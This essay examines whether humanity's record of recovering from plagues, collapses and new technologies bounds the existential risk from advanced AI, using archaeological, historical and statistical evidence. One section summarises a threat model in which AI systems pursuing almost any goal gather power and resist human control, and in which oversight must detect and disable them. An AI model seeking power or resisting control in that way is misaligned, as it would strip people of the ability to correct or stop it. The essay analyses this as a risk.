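# Does humanity's recovery from past shocks limit the risk from advanced AI?

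## What is the argument from past resilience?

The resilience argument is that advanced AI poses a low existential risk because humanity has recovered from past shocks. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work and can pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. In its everyday form, the argument is that people have come through plagues, famines, world wars, the fall of empires and many disruptive machines, so they will come through advanced AI as well.

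Resilience combines resistance, the ability to withstand a shock, and recovery, the ability to regain what the shock took away. The argument rests mainly on recovery. The Black Death, for example, did serious damage to Europe, but Europe later recovered.

Written out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity has met many severe shocks.
2. Humanity recovered from all of them.
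3. Advanced AI is like those shocks in the respects that made recovery possible.
4. So an existential catastrophe from advanced AI is improbable.

The argument is inductive, so true premises would make its conclusion more likely but not certain. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on what "humanity" means. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out, and many conquered peoples never regained their states, so the premise is plausible only for the species or for civilisation as a whole. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which people who use the argument often leave unstated.

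"Improbable" is also vague, since it could describe a risk of 1% or 10%. An easier question to answer is how much the record of survival should change someone's estimate of the risk, whatever that estimate was to begin with. Someone could accept the argument and lower their estimate from 50% to 40%, while someone else could reject it entirely and stay at 1% for other reasons, such as doubting that anyone will build advanced AI.

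### What would count as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. A collapse is a rapid, large loss of population, political order or economic complexity, which may or may not be followed by recovery. Either can happen without the other. A war that killed half of all people would be a collapse, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. An existential catastrophe could also happen without killing anyone. People might live comfortably under a system that they could never remove or redirect. This would be disempowerment, the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future.

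With those distinctions in place, the everyday argument turns out to be three arguments, each with its own record.

The longest of the three records is the survival of our species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, through ice ages, eruptions and epidemics, without dying out. This record could bound the chance of extinction, but it doesn't show how well the survivors lived, since it would be unbroken even if only a few thousand people had been left scraping by on one coast.

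Another claim is that people have always rebuilt civilisation. The record for this claim covers the five thousand years or so in which there have been cities and states to lose, and it could put an upper limit on the chance of a collapse with no recovery. This record is harder to interpret than the first, because whether a region "recovered" depends on what has to return (its population, cities or institutions) and how many centuries we allow for it.

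The most common version in public debate is that societies have always adapted to new technology. Power looms, electricity and computers all destroyed livelihoods, but the societies that adopted them ended up richer. Economists have studied many such cases closely, but most of these technologies posed no risk of human extinction. The record could therefore put an upper bound on the social harm from AI, such as lasting unemployment or political upheaval, but not on the risk of extinction without further argument.

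The argument goes wrong when someone uses evidence from one version to support the conclusion of another, usually by citing the looms to dismiss extinction. Even together, the three records don't cover every existential catastrophe. If people permanently lost control of events while everyone survived and nothing collapsed, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not break the first or second record.

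### A bound is not an estimate

A bound is the highest probability consistent with the evidence, while an estimate is a best guess at the probability itself. If a dam that has stood for 100 years had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have had only a 0.6% chance of lasting this long (0.95^100), so its survival is strong evidence against 5%. At 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. The dam's survival therefore supports a ceiling of around a few per cent a year, but does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1% or from zero. Estimating the risk below that ceiling requires other evidence, such as an inspection of the concrete.

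The ceiling also applies only to loads the dam has already carried. If the valley upstream is about to get twice its usual rain, the dam's hundred-year record is weaker evidence of its safety, and estimating how much weaker requires engineering knowledge as well as the dam's age.

A sound resilience argument would likewise set an upper limit on the risk from the kinds of shocks people have already faced, and premise 3 would have to extend that limit to AI. Forecasters who put a number on AI risk try instead to estimate the risk itself, which could be below or above that limit.

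### Why AI might be an existential danger at all

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case for danger to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. To support the first, Cappelen and colleagues cite the predictable gains from more computing power, the money and talent in the field, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. They add that the systems need not be superhuman, since millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous enough. They base the second premise on conflicting interests. Companies will train AI workers to advance some people's aims against other people's. AI systems run on energy and hardware that people also want. And a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather power and resist control, because both help it reach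 that goal. They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect one of the two premises to fail, and Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways this could happen into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, powerful systems arrive, but their goals give them no reason to destroy people. Under oversight, people can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do give them a reason. Disaster requires all four to fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk is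 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Svarc (2025) disputes the second premise in *Defending Alignment*, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown why powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people at all. Svarc notes that states also have clashing aims but do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between states depends on deterrence, which requires rivals of roughly comparable strength.

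None of the four is a story of recovery, but resilience could enter in two places. One is the cultural plateau. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are a likely route to a ban, and they suggest that if an AI system wiped out half of humanity, the survivors would surely outlaw the technology for good. In that scenario, humanity recovers from a collapse and learns from it. But they are cautious about relying on such lessons. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship and Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States, but no such lesson has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years, and air pollution kills about seven million people a year without a general ban on what causes it. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds that resilience can decline without an accident to reveal it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had been cutting their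 cash reserves for decades, but because an overstretched bank could borrow from the others, there were few failures to alarm regulators. Anyone who judged the system by the number of shocks it had survived would have become more confident in it while it was weakening.

Recovery could also be added to the list of four as a separate survival story, in which powerful and hostile AI does terrible damage and people regroup and rebuild. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the method will overestimate the risk if it overlooks ways to survive. His main example is a world of many rival AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues accept that example as a fifth story and agree that their model gives "an upper bound rather than an exact estimate", but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come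 to a party by listing what might keep him away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. A host who knows the friend could miss a reason but will not be far wrong.

A recovery story with a 50% chance would halve the risk, from 6.25% to about 3.1%, if the other four also had a 50% chance each. One with a 10% chance would lower the risk only to 5.6%. The chance that matters here is the chance that people recover given that powerful AI exists, its goals are hostile and oversight has already failed. The historical record would have to provide evidence about that situation, which is much more specific than "a severe shock".

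### Who makes the argument

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer evidence that people really use the resilience argument. They used language models to break down guests' opinions into chains of premises in 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has hosted many leading figures in AI. Two models worked separately, and a third compared and merged their results. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, of which 82 concerned existential risk (43 pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral). Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the public, and the premises are the models' paraphrases rather than the guests' words.

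A later revision of the study lists 70 lines of reasoning about existential risk, one of which is titled "Surviving existential threats builds civilizational resilience". The argument is that humanity has repeatedly lived on the verge of destruction, and that the pressure produced innovation, adaptation and resilience. This is bolder than the four-step argument above, because it makes past shocks a source of strength as well as evidence of it. Truong and colleagues found it in only three chains from two speakers, while ten speakers said that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Three speakers made the contrary argument that a first failure with superintelligent AI might be fatal, leaving nobody to learn from it.

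The technology version is far more common and comes up mainly in the debate about jobs. Eight speakers argued that new work has always made up for the work that machines destroyed. In the study's original analysis, 70% of the underlying causal disagreements about employment, of which there were only 23, were about whether history is a reliable guide. Disagreements about extinction were mostly about whether AI is an artefact that engineers can design to be safe or a process that will surprise them.

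Some proponents do apply the technology version of the argument to extinction. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he appeared on the podcast in 2024, called sudden-takeover scenarios implausible, partly because engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. Truong and colleagues reconstruct the step from jet engines to AI as the premise that "AI safety development will follow patterns similar to other complex technologies". They label this premise implicit because LeCun did not state it, and the models supplied it because his conclusion needs it. It is the technology version of premise 3.

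The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was blunter in an interview reported by Fortune (2023), where he saw "a lot of hysterical freakout happening right now" over AI and likened it to "some of the COVID hysteria". This is loosely related to the resilience argument, though it compares fears rather than recoveries. Like that argument, it is reassuring only if AI is similar to the things that people panicked about and then got over.

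The first version, about the survival of the species, relies less on history than on how hard people are to kill. One guest on the podcast argued that an AI that brought down civilisation would stop working once the power stations and factories it depended on failed, while some humans would survive. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has since examined, scenario by scenario, whether AI could cause human extinction.

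### Five objections

Critics of the inference raise five objections:

- AI may be a new kind of danger, for which past plagues, wars and inventions do not supply the odds.
- Only survivors can look back, so any observer would find an unbroken record of survival, however great the danger had been.
- Change may come too fast for the slow adjustments by which societies recovered before.
- An advanced AI may plan around its target's defences, as no plague or asteroid does.
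- Some harms allow no recovery, so a record of recoveries contains no examples of them.

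## How well did humanity recover from plagues and collapses?

Humanity as a species has recovered very well from past plagues and collapses, but the record is mixed for particular populations, states and ways of life.

### Thirty thousand years of downturns

The widest survey of past recoveries comes from archaeology. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared population records from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, that together span 30,000 years. There are no censuses for most of that time, so the study used radiocarbon dates. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bones and other datable remains, so the number of dated remains from each period is a rough index of how many people lived in a region.

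For each region, Riris and colleagues fitted a curve of steady exponential growth and ran 1,000 simulations to see how far the index would stray from that curve by chance. They counted a downturn wherever the real index fell below the 90% range of the simulations, and they found 154. They then gave each downturn two scores, based on the index at its start (b), at its lowest point (x) and at its end (e):

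- resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)
- recovery = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Resistance is 1 if the population did not fall and 0 if it vanished. The second score, which Riris and colleagues call "resilience", measures only recovery. It is 1 if the population returned to its starting level and 0 if it stayed at its lowest point. If the index fell from 100 to 60 and then climbed to 90, resistance would be 0.43 and recovery 0.6.

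The median recovery score was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78% of what was lost. Only a third of the downturns cut the index by more than half. But recovery was slow. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. In 86% of cases, the index was still below its starting level when the downturn ended. This method counts a downturn as over once the index is back within the expected range, so some of those regions may have made up the rest later. Often, though, another downturn came first.

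Riris and colleagues also tested what might explain the scores, including the cause of the downturn, its pace, and how people fed themselves. The best predictor was how often downturns struck. Populations that suffered them more often lost less each time and regained more afterwards. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in recovery. Farming and herding societies had more frequent downturns than those that foraged at sea or relied on a mixture of food sources. Riris and colleagues infer that agriculture made people more vulnerable to shocks but also, through repeated exposure, better at coping with them.

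This is the best evidence for the bolder form of the resilience argument, which treats past shocks as a source of strength. How far it supports that claim depends on why frequent shocks went with better recovery. In *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* (2024), a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, Riris offers two explanations. The first is that people who had been through a drought learned to prepare for the next one. The second is filtering, in which only groups that already had useful tools and customs survived. Filtering makes the species more resilient, but not any one society. It also requires many societies, so that some can fail while others carry on, and it would offer little protection to a single global economy in which everyone depended on the same systems.

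The way Riris and colleagues measured frequency may also have produced part of the result. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence (first, second, tenth) by the downturn's length, so shorter downturns counted as more frequent. Shorter downturns are also likely to be shallower, so frequency would correlate somewhat with resistance even if nobody had learned anything from earlier downturns.

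The data have other limits. Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturns, so their sample cannot show how often populations absorbed a shock without any visible loss. The cause is unknown in 65 of the 154 cases. An index of human activity also cannot distinguish a population that recovered from one that newcomers replaced. If a valley emptied and strangers settled it a century later, the index would record a recovery.

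### The Black Death

*Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) found that western European cities had, on average, regained their pre-plague populations two centuries after the Black Death. The plague killed an estimated 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, and 50% to 60% in England, France, Italy and Spain. The paper traced 165 cities, which held about 60% of western Europe's urban population in 1300. In the first century, a city's population fell by a further 8.7 percentage points for every extra 10 points of plague mortality, but after two centuries this effect had disappeared.

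Jedwab and colleagues attribute the recovery mostly to the fact that the plague killed people but destroyed no buildings, roads or fields. Cities with good farmland nearby, or on a coast, a river or a trade route, were still attractive places to live, and people moved in from areas where fewer had died. Cities without those advantages did worse, and some never recovered. The average doesn't show these losses because other cities ended up larger than before.

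Life got better for many survivors of the Black Death. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Koyama, Johnson and Jedwab) reports that wages and income per person rose after the plague, although the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe.

The plague also spared more of the continent than historians used to think. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, used ancient pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries to compare the century before the plague with the century after it in 21 regions. When many farm workers die, fields go out of use, so there is less cereal pollen in the mud and, some years later, more pollen from the shrubs and trees that take over. The study found devastation in some regions and little or no effect in others. Cereal growing shrank and forest returned in central Italy, for example, while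 farming expanded in Poland.

The older view arose partly because the surviving records come largely from towns, while at least three quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside. If Izdebski and colleagues are right, estimates that half of Europe died are probably too high. The Black Death would also be a somewhat weaker test of resilience, because Europe would have recovered from a set of regional disasters, with healthy regions in between, rather than from one that struck everywhere.

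### Societies that never came back

Norse society in Greenland adapted but still disappeared. Riris and colleagues recount that the settlers turned to a narrow diet of seafood, which protected them when crops failed but left them more exposed as the North Atlantic cooled over the longer term.

The western Roman Empire is harder to classify. Its countryside had been losing people long before imperial power collapsed, so the fall was less sudden than it sounds. The region's population eventually grew far beyond its Roman level, but the empire never returned. Its culture survived in part. In a draft on whether a collapsed civilisation would rebuild, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez points out that modern Western political institutions still look a lot like Roman ones. But she also writes that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, even though the Pantheon and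 the Colosseum were still standing.

Rodriguez gives two more examples of lost abilities. Islanders in the Vanuatu archipelago forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck on their island for generations. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and a boom in cast iron, which some historians regard as the start of an industrial revolution. This progress stalled in the 13th century, as the dynasty fell, and the first full industrial revolution came about five hundred years later, in Britain. Few people would call the Song case a failure of the species to recover, but such a long delay matters if the question is what humanity could become as well as whether it survives.

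The end of a state was not always a disaster for the people living in it. The political scientist James C. Scott argues that most people in the earliest agricultural civilisations lived shorter and worse lives than they would have outside them. If so, some of them may have been better off when the state that taxed them collapsed. But a collapse that left most people no worse off was not a severe shock to them, so their survival is weak evidence that people can withstand severe shocks.

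### What the recoveries had in common

Four conditions turn up repeatedly in the cases that ended well:

1. Survivors lived in many separate places. A drought or an epidemic could empty one region without touching another, and no single failure could reach everyone.
2. Some neighbours were unharmed. They supplied migrants, food, seed and trade, as the healthier parts of Europe did after 1352. (In the Americas after 1492, the healthy newcomers were conquerors, and they supplied no such help.)
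3. Knowledge and tools survived. Europeans who outlived the plague still had their ploughs, roads and buildings, and enough people who knew how to use them.
4. The hazard ended by itself. The epidemic burned out and the rains came back, whether or not anyone had worked out how to stop the damage.

Hiroshima shows how much the second condition can help recovery. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez describes a city with about 90% of its buildings burnt or reduced to rubble and about a third of its population dead (Jedwab and colleagues put the deaths at 20%). Trains were running again by about the second day, and the water pumps were working within days. A bank whose staff had nearly all died reopened within the week. But the rest of Japan still had railway workers, bank clerks and spare parts to send,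 and nobody could have sent them if every city in the world had been in the same state.

None of the four conditions was strictly necessary for recovery. Plague came back to Europe many times after 1352, and cities recovered anyway. But the conditions make it much easier to check the third premise of the resilience argument, that AI is like past shocks in the respects that made recovery possible. The more an AI disaster would leave these conditions in place, the more the historical record should lower estimates of existential risk from AI.

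### Would a collapse today end in extinction?

All of these cases were local or regional. Nobody has seen a global collapse, so predictions of what would follow one have to rely on smaller collapses. According to a literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would take events that were either very improbable in the past or have no precedent.

Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* is the most detailed attempt to do this. She imagined three catastrophes and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and government, failing together for more than six months. Her conclusions ranged from "exceedingly unlikely" to "fairly unlikely", and she defined each phrase as a range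 of probabilities. The last column below shows these ranges, as quoted by Grilo (2022) in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

| Catastrophe | Share killed | Survivors at first | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| Nuclear war with nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure and climate | 1% to 10% |
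| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure and climate | 10% to 30% |

Many more people would die after the initial catastrophe. In the pandemic case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, but if it did, she expects fighting over food to leave between 10 million and 100 million people alive. After a nuclear winter, she expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions to survive. In the worst case, she thinks natural disasters and disease would probably reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands. She puts the minimum viable population, the number with enough genetic variety to repopulate the planet, at 100 to 1,000. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the catastrophe leaves fewer than some number between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors.

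Her case for survival relies on conditions that also helped in the historical recoveries. Nuclear winter would be much milder in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, and the cooling would last ten years at most. Survivors would also have what she calls a grace period, when they could live on leftover food, fuel and medicine while learning to farm. Its length depends on how many people share the supplies. Her analysis estimates several months to a year for billions of survivors, although in the interview with Wiblin and Harris she said the food would last half of today's population only days or weeks. With 800,000 survivors, food would spoil before they could eat it all.

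Rodriguez also calculates the chance of extinction if the survivors live in n separate groups, each with a probability p of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, this chance is pⁿ. For 80 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, it is 45% (0.99^80). Rodriguez would put the chance for a group of that size at no more than 90%, which makes the chance of extinction about 1 in 5,000, but she accepts that someone else could reasonably believe 99%. For eight groups of 100,000 people, each with an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 17%.

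This result depends mostly on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Rodriguez acknowledges that if they are correlated, her calculation will underestimate the risk. It could do so by a huge margin. If there were a 5% chance that a single cause would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, whether there were 80 groups or 80,000. Under condition 1, then, separation between groups protects humanity, and adding more groups helps only if they do not share the same danger.

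Rodriguez describes the analysis as a first step. She spent about one to ten hours on most of the individual questions, and her sources ranged from academic papers and expert interviews to popular books and unvetted websites. She treats her extinction figures as an upper bound because a population that fell below the viable minimum might still recover. But the true risk could still be above her range if she has misjudged how violent people would be or how often disasters would strike them.

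One reader who commented on the analysis thought its pandemic scenario was far too gloomy. If half of humanity died, this reader argued, the survivors could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running, and each person would have more food and fuel than before. Another reader thought the analysis was too optimistic. This reader expected industry to collapse because workers would stay home to avoid infection, and worried that billions of hungry people would hunt edible animals to extinction, leaving later hunter-gatherers with less to eat than their ancestors had.

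### Lost skills and depleted fuels

Most people today do not know how to live without shops and running water. Rodriguez takes this objection seriously and cites cases collected by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In one, the Franklin expedition, more than a hundred well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia. The explorers did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the land, tools and skills to carry on. Others could learn from books, she argues. She checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved Henrich's explorers.

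Books would help less with skills that people learn mainly by practice. According to Henrich, most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a craft improves only because a few end up better. A small population may have no such exceptional pupils, so its skills can decline from one generation to the next. This could happen to a group of survivors large enough to avoid extinction but too small to maintain modern medicine or engineering.

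A second industrial revolution would have less easily accessible coal and oil, because earlier generations have already dug up much of it. In her draft on rebuilding, Rodriguez argues that enough remains for at least one more attempt. In 2018, a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850, and survivors could reach the mine's coal without advanced machinery. Charcoal could make up some of the shortfall. She is less sure that the resources would last through several collapses.

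Rodriguez estimates that survivors would take roughly 100 to 3,700 years to rebuild industry. She starts from a guess that industry would take about 10,000 years to emerge again from farming if history were rerun, then estimates that survivors could go 3 to 90 times faster because they would have books, ruins and scrap metal to learn from. Her pessimistic version, which assumes that the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident, gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

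That range comes from multiplying several guesses. The largest, which she calls very speculative, is that surviving institutions and values would speed up rebuilding by 5 to 10 times. Without it, the other factors multiply to between 0.5 and 9, so her main estimate would become about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and rebuilding could take longer than it did the first time.

Her figures for population growth may be too optimistic as well. In the interview, she estimates that humanity could make up a 90% loss in about 100 years if it grew as fast as it did in the 1960s, or in about 240 years at the pace of earlier farming societies. Europe's cities grew more slowly, averaging only about 0.26% a year as they made up a 40% loss over two centuries. At that rate, recovering from a 90% loss would take some 900 years. Repeated outbreaks of plague held the cities back, and people with modern knowledge of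 hygiene might do better, but this is how fast people recovered from the best-studied disaster of this kind.

Even a slow recovery avoids permanent loss if nothing else kills the survivors first. Rodriguez estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance of regaining a technological civilisation, using a rate of natural extinction inferred from how long the genus *Homo* has existed. With a higher rate, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, the bottom of her range drops to 32%. When she published the draft in 2022, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and that she now considered permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was climate change. If the planet became too hot for farming to restart easily, it could stay that way for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than a nuclear winter would last.

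Both pieces of work leave out some outcomes. One commenter was less worried about extinction than about survivors regaining nuclear or biological weapons before treaties and stable governments. The commenter also feared that civilisation might come back with worse values and never improve. Either could happen even if population and technology fully recovered.

Grilo applied Rodriguez's judgments to AI. He started with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, which implied a 7.2% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of people this century. He estimated about a 39% chance that such a loss would end in extinction, using Rodriguez's figures and some guesses of his own about damage to infrastructure and climate. This brought his overall estimate of extinction from AI to 2.8%, so in his model the ability of survivors to recover removes more than half of the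 risk. But Rodriguez's judgments were about wars and pandemics, in which the worst of the killing is over when the survivors start to rebuild, and Grilo did not adjust them for an AI system that was still running.

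## How much can a survival record say about a new danger?

A survival record is strong evidence about dangers people have faced for a very long time, but weak evidence about a new one. The same formula applies in both cases, and the results differ mostly because the records differ in length.

### A ceiling on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated what the long survival of *Homo sapiens* implies about the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, eruptions and disease. Nobody can measure that risk directly, because our species has never died out. A survival time covers every natural hazard at once, including any that researchers might miss if they listed the hazards and added up their odds.

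The derivation starts from the hazard rate, μ, which is the chance per year that a given disaster happens (here, extinction). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that μ is constant, which fits the fossil record of many groups of animals fairly well. The chance of surviving t years is then:

e^(−μt)

If μ were 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in a million per year, it would be 82%. As with the dam that had stood for a century, survival is strong evidence only against the higher rate.

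To find a ceiling, the paper compares each rate with one so low (1 in 100 million a year) that survival would have been almost certain. The relative likelihood, L, is the chance of survival at the first rate divided by the chance at the second. Since the second chance is very close to 1, L is almost exactly e^(−μt). Solving for μ gives the highest rate that passes a chosen cut-off:

μ = ln(1/L) / t

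Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 200,000 years as a cautious estimate of our species' age. With L = 0.1, ln(1/L) is 2.3, and dividing by 200,000 gives a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year. They have "modest confidence" in this ceiling. With L at one in a million, ln(1/L) is 13.8 and the ceiling is 1 in 14,000 a year, which they regard as nearly certain. For the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the ceiling with L = 0.1 is 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century, the three ceilings come to about 0.1%, 0.7% and 0.01%.

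A relative likelihood of 0.1 for a given rate means that survival would have been a tenth as probable at that rate as at a rate near zero, not that there is a 10% chance the true rate is that high. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe in a high rate should divide the odds they give it by ten, but those odds may still be high.

Other evidence about extinction mostly agrees with these ceilings. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year that a given species goes extinct. The median species in the human family tree lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years.

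Humanity can evidently survive a supervolcanic eruption. One estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years, which would break the 1 in 87,000 ceiling if every such eruption killed everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

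The paper also corrects for the fact that only survivors can do this calculation. Under the assumptions it describes as plausible, the correction barely changes the ceilings.

### Risks that have grown

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. When the hazard rate varies, the chance of survival depends on the sum of the yearly rates, so the record can bound only that sum (or, equally, the average). At the 0.1 cut-off, the sum has to stay below 2.3. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year for 200,000 years adds up to 2.3, but so does a rate of zero for 199,900 years followed by 2.3% a year for the last century. The survival record fits both histories equally well, though people alive today would be in serious danger under the second.

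Neanderthals, for example, split from our lineage about 588,000 years ago, so 45,000 years ago they had a survival record of more than 540,000 years. The formula would have given them an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 236,000 a year. They were extinct within several thousand years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some of its relatives to extinction. The Neanderthals' ceiling could have been sound for cold, hunger and disease, but it did not cover the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

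The record can still help us assess an old danger that modern life has made worse. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping us out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, for this to be true, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if we use the lowest upper limit on that risk. Critics of the claim can then dispute whether the risk has grown that much. We can't run the same test on advanced AI because it has no prehistoric rate to multiply.

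### Eighty-one years and four years

A new danger needs a record of its own, which starts when the danger does. The table applies the 0.1 cut-off to five records. (When μ is large, the chance of disaster within a year is 1 − e^(−μ), which is a little lower than μ.)

| Record | Length in years | Highest annual risk that passes | The same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |
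| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Cities and states | 5,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% | 94% |
| Widely used, capable AI | 4 | 44% | Over 99.9% |

The records in the last two rows rule out very little. Eighty-one years without a nuclear catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk high enough to make one almost inevitable within a century. The AI record, if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, rules out only annual risks so high that hardly anyone has proposed them. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% at the same cut-off would take about 230 years without a catastrophe.

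Even the 44% figure makes the AI record look more informative than it is, because it counts four years with weak systems as four years of exposure to advanced AI. The systems of 2023 were much weaker than the ones people worry about.

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, so they don't show that the true risk is high. A record this short should barely change what someone already believes about it.

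For nuclear weapons, the near misses are more informative than the number of years without nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take his lower figure and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction through nuclear winter. On those assumptions, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound for all natural causes together and more than 250 times their tightest.

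This comparison supports their view that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but not very firmly. It relies on one man's judgement and an assumed 0.1%, and it uses the year most historians would call the most dangerous. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year since 1945, the average risk would have been about 1 in 243,000 a year, well under the 1 in 87,000 ceiling. The case for a higher average therefore depends on other dangerous years or other dangers. There were certainly other dangerous moments, such as in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

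Near misses could worry us, because they show that the danger was real, or reassure us, because people stopped short each time. Two escapes are too few to show which reaction is right. If each crisis had a 68% chance of ending in war, there would still have been a 10% chance of escaping both. Historians can learn more by asking why each crisis ended as it did, since an escape that depended on one officer's hunch is less reassuring than one that depended on several independent safeguards.

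### Counting recoveries instead of years

A defender of the resilience argument could object that we should count how many shocks people have faced and how often they recovered, rather than count years, because most years contain no severe shock. For the sake of argument, this version assumes premise 3, that AI is like past shocks in the relevant respects.

Suppose historians agreed on a list of twenty severe shocks, all of which humanity recovered from. If each shock had carried a 30% risk of preventing recovery, the chance of twenty recoveries would have been less than 0.1%, so the record would nearly rule out a risk that high. But twenty recoveries would have had a 12% chance (0.9^20) if the risk per shock had been 10%, and a 36% chance if it had been 5%. The record therefore leaves room for a risk per shock that most people would consider intolerable.

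To get from this ceiling to an estimate requires a further assumption. The best-known one leads to the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the 18th century. After s successes in n trials, the rule gives the next trial this chance of success:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After twenty recoveries from twenty shocks, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 21/22 chance, or about 95.5%, of recovering from the next one, which leaves about a 4.5% chance of not recovering. The rule assumes that, before any shocks, the unknown chance of recovery, p, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Twenty recoveries in a row have probability p^20, so we weight each value of p by p^20. The weighted average of p is the integral of p^21 divided by the integral of p^20, both from 0 to 1, which is (1/22) / (1/21), or 21/22.

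With no trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of recovery, which is a strange starting point for anyone who already knows something about how resilient people are. Laplace's own example was the sunrise, and he added that someone who understood the mechanism behind the days and seasons would be far more confident than the rule allows. Such knowledge could also make someone less confident than the rule implies. An engineer who has seen a crack in a bridge shouldn't discount it because people have crossed safely for twenty years.

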